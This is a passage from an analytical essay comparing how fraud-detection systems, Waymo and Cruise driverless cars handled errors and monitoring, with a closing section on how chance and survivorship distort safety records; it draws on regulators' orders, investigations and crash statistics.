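| | Card-fraud scoring | Michigan's MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a false alarm puts at risk | One payment | Up to six years of benefits, plus penalties | Repayments and fines, often thousands of euros |
| How the person can undo it | Confirm the purchase or pay another way | Reply online in 10 days or appeal in 30, often without knowing of the accusation | Challenge the decision without seeing the reasons, after long delays |
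| Who has to prove the case | The bank, when a customer disputes a debit payment | In practice the claimant, since silence counted as fraud | The parent |
| How errors come to light | The customer's reply, or a later dispute | Lawsuits, press reports and federal pressure, after about two years | A political scandal, after several years |
| What the operator gains from a false alarm | Usually nothing | Repayments and penalties | Repayments and fines |

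None of these rows concerns the model's accuracy. In Michigan, the software averaged earnings and used bad data, and in the Netherlands the algorithm directed suspicion at particular groups. Officials and legislators decided most of what followed, including the size of the penalties, who bore the burden of proof and that silence would be treated as guilt. Gilman attributes the vast majority of the Dutch accusations to administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting by the algorithm, so a better algorithm would have prevented only some of them.

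The harm from false alarms depends heavily on what each flag triggers. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent. A model that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments will flag 900 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments. About 92% of its flags are false alarms, almost the same share as in the reviewed MiDAS cases. Customers will tolerate this if each flag leads to a text message, but thousands of people would face financial ruin if each one led to a demand for four times their benefits.

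The two kinds of operator also had opposite financial incentives. Michigan's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, so the agency's revenue grew with its errors. By 2014, the agency had ample warning from appeal cases, but it didn't stop the automated decisions until 2015. The legislature required human involvement in 2017.

### Wells Fargo's account freezes

Having a human check the software, as Michigan's critics asked, isn't enough if the action that follows is too drastic. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, had employees review the accounts its system flagged and still harmed more than a million customers. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later took action against the bank.

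The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how, from at least 2011 to October 2016, an automated system at Wells Fargo flagged deposits that might be fraudulent, such as bad cheques. If the bank then believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the customer's whole account and any others they held. Customers lost access to all their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the funds. Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting the findings, and was paying more than $160 million in compensation.

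In its public announcement, the CFPB blamed a faulty automated filter but also criticised Wells Fargo for freezing accounts when it could have taken other action. The remedy addressed the freezes by having the bank hold only the suspicious deposit when that was enough to prevent further fraud. Wells Fargo had already begun doing this, and the CFPB's order required it to continue. The bank could still block an account when a smaller step would not work.

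This is a fairer test of scope than comparing Visa with Michigan, because the same bank kept looking for the same kind of fraud but took narrower action in response. But the order doesn't include the number of customers harmed after the change, so we can't tell from it how much harm the narrower action prevented.

### Bank of America and the disputed withdrawals

Bank of America's case shows that good data and an interest in keeping customers do not guarantee that a private company will run a safe fraud system. In 2020 the bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits on prepaid cards. Criminals were stealing heavily from both the cards and the benefit programmes. The District Court's order cites the California auditor's estimate of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent claims in that state.

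If a cardholder disputed a withdrawal as theft before 28 September 2020, Bank of America employees might compare its location with the person's usual habits, look at footage from the cash machine or call the cardholder. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank replaced these checks on that date with an automated filter that had three indicators. If a dispute met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and, for most of the following months, froze the card account.

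The filter was crude. According to the District Court's order, any disputed cash machine withdrawal triggered the first indicator, whatever else the bank knew about the case. An internal presentation that month acknowledged that finding real fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

The filter screened people's fraud complaints rather than their purchases, which disabled the procedure that normally corrects a fraud model's mistakes. A person whose benefits had already been stolen lost both the chance of a refund and access to whatever remained. The state also could not pay new benefits into a frozen account.

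The other protections failed as well. To unfreeze an account in California, customers generally had to prove their identity to the state's benefits agency, which in August 2020 was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers, legal aid groups or the press. It promised "zero liability" for unauthorised payments if customers reported them in reasonable time, but it avoided paying a refund each time it denied a claim. It also reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had granted after investigation.

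The CFPB found that the bank used the filter alone to reject about 188,000 disputes from more than 100,000 people. Some cardholders faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. The bank paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty without admitting the findings. The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* (2022) also records a separate $125 million fine from another regulator.

In March 2021 the bank replaced the freeze with a block that cardholders could lift by proving their identity directly to the bank. This limited the filter's scope and made one error easier to undo, but the same filter still rejected disputes, so the change did not help people waiting to get stolen money back. The CFPB's finding that the freezes were an unfair practice in California covers the period up to that change, while its finding that the bank failed to investigate disputes properly covers the period until June.

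A court had to correct the rest. A summary by the law firm Orrick (2021) describes a June 2021 injunction that barred the bank from considering the filter's results when it resolved disputes. The litigation continues. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Altshuler Berzon, reports that in August 2026 a judge allowed classes of more than 100,000 Californians to take their main claims to trial.

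The case fits the argument for narrow scope but doesn't prove it. The bank introduced a crude filter in an emergency, and the CFPB found that it knew or should have known that the filter would be wrong in some cases. Better testing might have prevented much of the harm. Like MiDAS, the filter also applied fixed rules, so its failure is poor evidence about the accuracy of models that learn from data. The case does show that even a private operator with strong technical advantages can cause serious failures once it removes the means of correcting errors.

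### What false alarms cost and who counts them

Card companies publish much more about the fraud they stop than about the honest customers they refuse. Visa estimated in 2019 that its system helped banks prevent $25 billion of fraud a year, and its later estimates are $26 billion and $28 billion. These are Visa's estimates for its own product, and they are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened if a stopped payment had gone through. If an honest purchase were refused and wrongly counted as fraud, the system would look better.

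Another of Visa's figures offers indirect evidence of false declines. Fabara reports that replacing card numbers with single-purpose digital codes, called tokens, is associated with 35% less online fraud and an approval rate nearly five percentage points higher. If issuers approve more payments while fraud falls, some of the extra payments refused without tokens probably came from honest customers. But the five-point difference is not an estimate of false declines, because merchants that use tokens may also attract different customers, and banks refuse payments for other reasons, such as an empty account.

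An issuer could better estimate its error rate by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and counting the later disputes. It would lose some money to fraud but learn how many of those customers were honest. Without such a test, even the issuer doesn't know its full error rate.

The cost of frozen accounts is clearer, though often only after regulators or courts investigate. Wells Fargo's compensation averaged roughly $160 per customer. The CFPB estimated that Bank of America's cardholders lost hundreds of millions of dollars in total, which suggests thousands of dollars each. Compensation and loss are different measures, but both are far above the usual cost of a refused purchase.

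Individual cases are harder to classify. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer who says that Bank of America closed his business account with about $50,000 in it and that he still couldn't get the money after 18 months. The freeze would be an AI incident only if an automated system contributed to it, and a customer has little means of finding out whether one did.

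### An easier task or a better practice

The main objection is that card issuers may not be positive deviants, because they don't face the same constraints as a benefits agency. An issuer can act before the money leaves, and most of its customers have another way to pay. Michigan was trying to recover money it had paid out years earlier, from people who might have spent it. Visa's record may be better only because refusing purchases is safer than recovering benefits, in which case Michigan could learn little from it.

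Operators choose much of their system's scope, and others can copy that choice without a more accurate model. Wells Fargo kept its system on the same task but reduced the action it took. Bank of America had investigated disputes individually before it introduced the filter, and later found a way to let customers unblock their own cards. Michigan could have used MiDAS to select cases for investigators, contacted people by post and waited for a proper answer before demanding money.

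Such limits have drawbacks. Investigators cost money, and a bank that holds one deposit instead of freezing an account may let a determined thief take the rest. Bank of America could fairly say that it faced more disputes than its staff could examine, but its change in March 2021 shows that it had a gentler option than the account freezes it had used for months. Human review has limits too. Gilman notes a continuing lawsuit that accuses Michigan's agency of still freezing benefits improperly, despite its promise in a 2017 settlement to have people check every accusation.

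The reply is strongest where an operator can divide a large decision into small ones, or delay the irreversible part until someone has checked it. Fraud detection often allows this, because the operator can hold money and return it. Other tasks allow it less, such as running driverless cars, where a company can restrict the area its vehicles operate in but can't reverse a collision.

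## The case for monitoring and quick correction: driverless cars

A driverless car company can't undo a collision or test for everything its cars will meet on the road. The argument for monitoring is that safe operators expect some faults to remain after testing, notice them early, and correct them before anyone is badly hurt.

Waymo, a Google subsidiary that runs driverless taxis, is the best-measured case in AI. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, even under assumptions less favourable than Waymo's own. It is less clear that monitoring is the reason. In autumn 2026 Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, months after a recall for a similar fault. The usual comparison with its failed rival Cruise is mostly about how Cruise behaved after a serious failure, so it can't explain why the failure happened.

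### Organisations that rarely fail

The idea comes from research on organisations that do dangerous work with very few disasters. Karlene Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) draws on fieldwork in three such organisations: the US air traffic control system, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company whose grid included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All three ran hazardous, complicated technology far more reliably than organisation theory predicted. The researchers called them *high-reliability organisations*.

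Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the explanation into five habits. The most important here is "preoccupation with failure", which means treating a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one. Weick and his colleagues retell how a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. The other habits are distrusting simple explanations, watching current operations closely, preparing to recover from errors, and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank.

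The Berkeley team visited only top performers and did not check whether organisations with bad records had the same habits, which weakens the research as evidence. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control also have generous budgets and decades of practice, which may help explain their good records.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, doubted that good habits could be enough. He argued that two properties make serious accidents inevitable. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee. In a *tightly coupled* one, each failure triggers the next before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device brings new interactions.

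Scott Sagan, a political scientist, raised a different objection after studying near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. Learning from small faults requires people to report them, and they often have reasons not to. A near miss can prevent an officer's promotion, embarrass a commander or bring in outside inspectors. People may therefore hide it, or describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. An organisation that hides its near misses can have the same clean record as one that learns from them, until an accident happens.

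Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both the Berkeley school and its opponents. One difficulty for both is that a reliable machine is not necessarily safe, since it can do exactly what its designers specified and still injure someone.

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas. They are tightly coupled, since a crash can unfold in a second or two. But their cameras and other sensors record what happens, so a fault is harder to hide from the company than a dropped spanner. The company can also stop the service, while air traffic controllers can't stop theirs with planes in the air.

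### How Waymo finds and corrects faults

Waymo limits where its cars can operate and loosens those limits in stages. Its cars run only in areas it has chosen, and until November 2026 only some of those areas included freeways. California law requires a similar progression. A company must first test with a safety driver in the car, then without one but with remote supervision, before it can operate commercially (Chen and Shladover, 2024, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*). Waymo also introduces new hardware gradually. In October 2026, it announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas before reaching other cities (Waymo, 2026).

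When a car encounters something it can't interpret, it can contact a human agent through a service called remote assistance, and the agent gives it more information about the scene. These requests help with the immediate problem and also give the company a list of situations its software has difficulty handling.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has a standing order that requires operators to report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Serious cases require further reports after 10 and 30 days. Human drivers report much less, and NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of their property-damage crashes and 32% of their injury crashes. Differences in reporting can also make a careful operator look worse than a careless one.

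Near misses are less visible to the public. During testing, California requires companies to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the occasions when the automated system gives up control or a safety driver takes over. Chen and Shladover point out that the state defined disengagements too loosely for consistent reporting. Once a company reaches the commercial stage, when its mileage starts to climb, the state requires only crash reports, and companies have stopped filing the mileage and disengagement reports.

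When Waymo finds a fault, it can change the software in every car. A human driver who learns from a mistake improves one driver, while a software correction improves the whole fleet. US regulators treat such a correction as a recall if it addresses a safety defect, even if no car goes back to a garage. The benefit of speed is easy to calculate:

expected injuries = miles per day × faults per mile × share of faults that injure someone × days until the fix

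Waymo's cars drove very roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or more than half a million a day. If a fault appears once every million miles and one case in fifty injures someone, it would cause an average of one injury every 100 days at 500,000 miles a day. Fixing it in 10 days would reduce the expected number of injuries to 0.1. If the fleet doubles in size, engineers must fix faults twice as fast to keep the expected number of injuries from each fault constant. A fault in shared software also affects every car at once.

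### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 841 crashes. It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about 3 instead of 58. These counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

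| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold, so the percentages depend heavily on how Waymo's researchers built the benchmark.

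The crash rate for human drivers comes from police records of injury crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It is the number of vehicles in those crashes divided by the miles people drove on the same kinds of road. Counting vehicles matters because a police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles, but there has been only one crash in 200 miles. In this example, comparing Waymo's cars with the second figure would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

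The researchers then make two adjustments. To allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about, they raise the human rate by dividing it by 0.68. They also weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area *i* × human crash rate in area *i*)

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If Waymo drives 75% of its miles in the centre, the benchmark is 5 per million miles, even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

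The adjustment for unreported crashes is the most obvious weak point, since the 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The comparison of crashes in which an airbag inflated uses no such adjustment and also shows an 82% advantage. Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people on board to hurt, but this should not affect the airbag comparison, because the company says its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

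Other limits are harder to remove. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier. It also covers everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company argued that a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy, and said it aimed for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver". Its public figures now measure the effect of replacing average driving instead. They can't yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because even 271 million miles is too few.

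Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of the analysis in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the latest figures, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of that type, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes (88, compared with 169), which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

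Insurance claims give a second measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features, so newer cars explain little of the difference. However, Waymo worked with the insurer Swiss Re on these studies. Chen and Shladover criticised an early one for estimating how far the insured people drove and for combining San Francisco with Phoenix, where driving is much easier.

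There is less independent evidence. Hawkins reported in The Verge that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage data. Its results for intersections are in the same direction as Waymo's, but this method can't show how often cars crash.

Chen and Shladover's study, funded by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, used reports to state and federal agencies on driving in San Francisco up to August 2023. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes of any kind per million miles, slightly fewer than the 15.5 for Uber drivers in 2020. But Waymo has to report every crash, however minor, while Uber drivers may leave some unreported, and none of Waymo's 14 crashes injured anyone. The Uber figures also provide a rough check on Waymo's current claim. About 24% of the Uber crashes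 involved an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. Waymo's current injury crash rate in the Bay Area is 82% below that figure, compared with 90% below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. The figures cover different years and slightly different places, and traffic was unusual in 2020, but those differences would not easily explain such a large advantage.

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe on city streets is therefore strong, but the evidence that monitoring made them safe is weaker. The company also tests each software release before using it, limits where its cars go, and programs them to obey speed limits. If correction after release were the main cause, the injury rate should fall as Waymo finds and fixes faults. Its headline figures can't show whether this happened because they combine all releases. The reduction relative to human drivers was already 80% at 7.1 million miles and is 82%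 now. These numbers are not strictly comparable, since the cities and methods have changed, but they suggest that the cars were already much safer than human drivers early on. Monitoring may have kept them that way as the service grew.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

These figures exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical comparison. Its corrections have also been least effective there.

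Waymo's trouble with construction zones was already months old by November 2026. In May, a Waymo carrying a couple from San Francisco sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

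The problem continued after the recall. Wilkins cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its reasons included three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Potter also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).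 Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only to California. Five areas had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second time that year Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned the closed lanes. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had reportedly already sent out an update for it. The closed-lane fault still had no final fix on 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

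A defender of Waymo can argue that all this shows monitoring worked. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries. On that account, the closed-lane entries were near misses, and Waymo withdrew from freeways across the country before one became a serious failure, going further than the regulator had ordered. The sailor on the Carl Vinson also interrupted operations over something that had not yet hurt anyone.

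The sequence of events supports a harsher view. Waymo knew of a similar fault by June at the latest. After it issued a recall, at least eight more of its cars entered closed lanes in about five weeks, and three more did so after it updated the software. Waymo had halted freeway rides once before that year, but this time it waited until the state intervened. A company preoccupied with failure would have halted them again after the first few entries in October and kept them halted until it had a fix that worked.

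The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. If one such entry in ten hurt somebody, eleven entries would still pass without injury almost a third of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). At the usual 95% confidence level, eleven harmless entries can't rule out an injury risk of nearly one in four per entry. People work on foot in construction zones, so any injury could easily be fatal.

Waymo was therefore good at finding this fault but poor at correcting it. After its software update failed to prevent further entries, California's scope limit did so on the state's freeways. Public crash data can also miss such events, because the federal order covers only crashes, and a car can drive through a work zone without touching anything. Police officers, road crews and passengers could see these near misses, which made them hard to hide, but many other near misses have no witnesses outside the company.

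### Cruise in the same city

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, is the natural *matched comparison*, meaning a failed deployment with a similar task and similar constraints. Both companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same federal and state regulators. Both restricted where their cars could go, had remote staff to help the cars, and had to report crashes under the same federal order. Cruise began driverless rides in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022.

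On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for an instant, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The fullest account is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors commissioned. The lawyers did not interview the regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the investigation with California's utilities commission, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

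Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian as well. The more revealing failure came afterwards, in several steps:

1. At the moment of impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects could see only the woman's raised leg, so the software misjudged her position and recorded a collision with the car's side instead of its front.
2. For a side collision, the software chose a milder response. Instead of an emergency stop, the car was to pull over in the outermost lane.
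3. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this.
4. The car set off again and reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

Exponent found no broken sensor or computer, and no software that failed to run as designed. Pulling over after a minor side collision is a sensible rule, but it became dangerous when combined with a blocked view and a mislabelled map, much as Perrow's theory predicts. The whole sequence took less than nine seconds, so no one watching remotely could have been relied on to interrupt it.

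### What Cruise told the regulators

A Cruise engineer posted a message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators that day. Notes from one preparatory meeting describe the dragging as "the biggest issue". But the company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, and one executive wrote that they were "under siege".

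At the meetings, Cruise's representatives tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, and planned to answer any questions. Poor internet connections probably kept the federal regulator and the Department of Motor Vehicles from seeing it properly. The representatives did not mention the dragging aloud, and nobody asked. Cruise also left it out of the written reports that the federal order required after one day and ten days, and included it only in the 30-day report. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing the first two reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers.

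Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. It noted that the company had sent the full video to the federal regulator within hours. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the Department of Motor Vehicles failed to notice the dragging.

This is close to the behaviour Sagan described. People under pressure concentrated on the part of the event that cleared them and stayed quiet about the rest. Cruise's silence in one meeting did not keep the dragging from the Department of Motor Vehicles for long, because the department learned of it from another government agency. Making companies report to several bodies that talk to each other is a partial remedy, since it makes failures harder to hide.

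The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise recalled its software, cut about a quarter of its workforce and lost much of its senior leadership. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. The crash badly damaged the company, but it was not the only reason the taxi service ended. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

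### Before and after the crash

Much of what people now say about Cruise comes from the investigation, which covered 205,000 documents and 88 interviews. Nobody has published a comparable search of Waymo's files. Investigators who search a company that thoroughly after a disaster will usually find confusion, poor supervision and messages expressing worry, and they might find some of the same at a company that hasn't had one. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker in November 2026, people would now see the June recall and the failed update as proof of a bad safety culture.

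Cruise's failure to speak plainly to regulators came after the injury and so can't have caused it. That failure may indicate how the company had treated bad news before, but Quinn Emanuel investigated the response to the crash and left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's wider operations to other experts.

A fairer comparison uses information that existed before the crash. Chen and Shladover revised their paper afterward, but their counts for San Francisco end in August 2023.

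| Service | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often per driverless mile as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover warn that these samples are too small to settle whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers, but the gap between the two companies is unlikely to be due to chance. Cruise drove 42% of their combined driverless miles, so with equal crash rates it would have had about 24 of the 58 crashes. It had 44, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 times. The companies may have driven at different hours or on different streets, and many of the crashes were minor. But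 the difference was already in the public record before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

Cruise was meanwhile advertising 65% fewer collisions than human taxi drivers over its first million driverless miles. The claim relied on a human crash rate of one per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, more than four times what Uber recorded. Chen and Shladover thought the researchers behind the higher figure might have counted some crashes twice. Uber's figure is probably too low, since drivers don't report every crash, so the right benchmark lies somewhere in between. Cruise's claim still shows how much better a company can make its record look by choosing a favourable benchmark.

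This comparison provides limited evidence about monitoring. Remote assistance, restricted areas and mandatory crash reports can't explain why Waymo did better, because Cruise had all three. Waymo may have used them better, tested more thoroughly or built a better driving system, and any of these would lower its crash rate. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need each company's internal list of near misses, with the dates when staff first noticed each fault and when the cars stopped making it. Waymo's closed-lane entries are a rare public example of part of such a list, and they show a fault that lasted for months.

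Monitoring might also have missed the flaw that injured the woman in San Francisco. It appeared only when a person was under the car and the software had misread the impact, and Cruise may never have encountered that combination before. By the company's own count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before that night without injuring a pedestrian.

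## The case for chance and survivorship

Serious failures are so rare that even a mediocre system usually runs for a long time without one. If many such systems are in use, some will keep a clean record for years by luck alone. Investigators then study those systems, partly because the unlucky ones are no longer in use. Before October 2023, for example, Cruise could have presented its five million miles without an injured pedestrian as proof of good engineering.

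Luck is a good explanation for a system's clean record if few people use it or its competitors also have clean records. It fails for some heavily used systems, including Waymo's cars on city streets, because a shortfall of hundreds of injuries from the expected number is too large to be chance. For most AI products, nobody has published the exposure figures needed to tell whether luck explains their records.

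### How often luck produces a clean record

Suppose a deployment has *n* opportunities to cause a serious failure, such as patients or miles, and each carries the same small probability *p*. If one outcome doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through all of them safely is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The expected number of failures, *m*, is n × p. When p is small, the chance of a clean record depends almost entirely on m:

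P(no serious failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−m)

If the expected number of serious failures in a deployment is one, there is a 37% chance of having none, and if the expected number is three, the chance is still 5%.

If 1,000 identical deployments each averaged one serious failure every three years, the expected number of failures per deployment, m, would be 1/3 after one year, and about 717 would have clean records. After nine years m would be 3, and about 50 would still be clean. Those 50 would be no safer than the other 950, and about 14 of them would be expected to have a serious failure in the tenth year, the same proportion as among the rest. An investigator who visited the 50 would still find many shared habits, and their managers could sincerely explain their success.

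A clean record also can't identify a positive deviant when nearly every record is clean. Manufacturers had recalled only 43 of the 903 AI medical devices that Ren and colleagues studied, so a device without a recall is typical, and its maker may have done nothing special.

### What zero failures can rule out

A clean record does rule out very high failure rates. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

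e^(−n × p) = 0.05, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a clinic has treated 3,000 patients without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Cruise's five million miles were compatible with one injured pedestrian every 1.7 million miles. The rule gives a slightly high limit when the sample is small. For Waymo's 11 closed-lane entries, it gives 27% instead of 24%. It also assumes that every failure was recorded.

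In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe in this way before selling them. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept such low confidence about a death rate.

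Waymo's cars have now driven almost the required 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only to an operator with no deaths. After one death, the calculation uses the probability of seeing either no deaths or one, and the condition becomes e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's general formula to extend this to more deaths.

| Deaths on the record | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
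|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

An operator can't avoid the longer distances by excluding crashes that another driver caused, because the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault. It also can't stop the count just before its first fatal crash.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. If driverless cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

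### Choosing the winners

A good result usually reflects both lasting quality and luck. The best performers of a period include the luckiest along with the most skilled, and the luck doesn't carry over. Their next results therefore tend to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

In the example of 1,000 identical deployments, about 283 have at least one serious failure in the first year. The next year their failures fall by about 72%, although nothing about them has changed. If their managers had all introduced a new safety procedure in between, it would seem to have caused the drop. The other 717 deployments would seem to have become less safe, because their failures would rise from zero.

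The best performers can even be worse than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts that appeared in the US singles charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 did best with their next single, so a record company would have done better to sign those acts.

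Liu and the organisation researcher Jerker Denrell had published a model in 2012 that explains this kind of reversal. In the model, success depends on skill and on how strongly early success leads to more success, for instance through word of mouth. If this feedback varies more than skill does, the biggest hits come mainly from acts that had early luck and strong feedback. A hit just outside the top group depends less on luck, so it is a better sign of skill.

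Low exposure can make a more dangerous product look safer. This resembles the reversal seen with hit songs, although safety records don't build on themselves as a song's popularity does. Suppose a popular AI product would have 10 serious failures on average over some period. A rival is twice as dangerous per use but gets only a hundredth of the use, so it would average 0.2. The rival has an 82% chance of having no serious failures, while the popular product has about 1 chance in 22,000. A list of products with no serious failures would probably include the more dangerous one and leave out the safer one.

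### Studying only the survivors

Denrell described a related danger in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Companies learn from one another, but most of those they can observe are survivors. A risky practice that makes no difference on average across all companies can look beneficial among the survivors.

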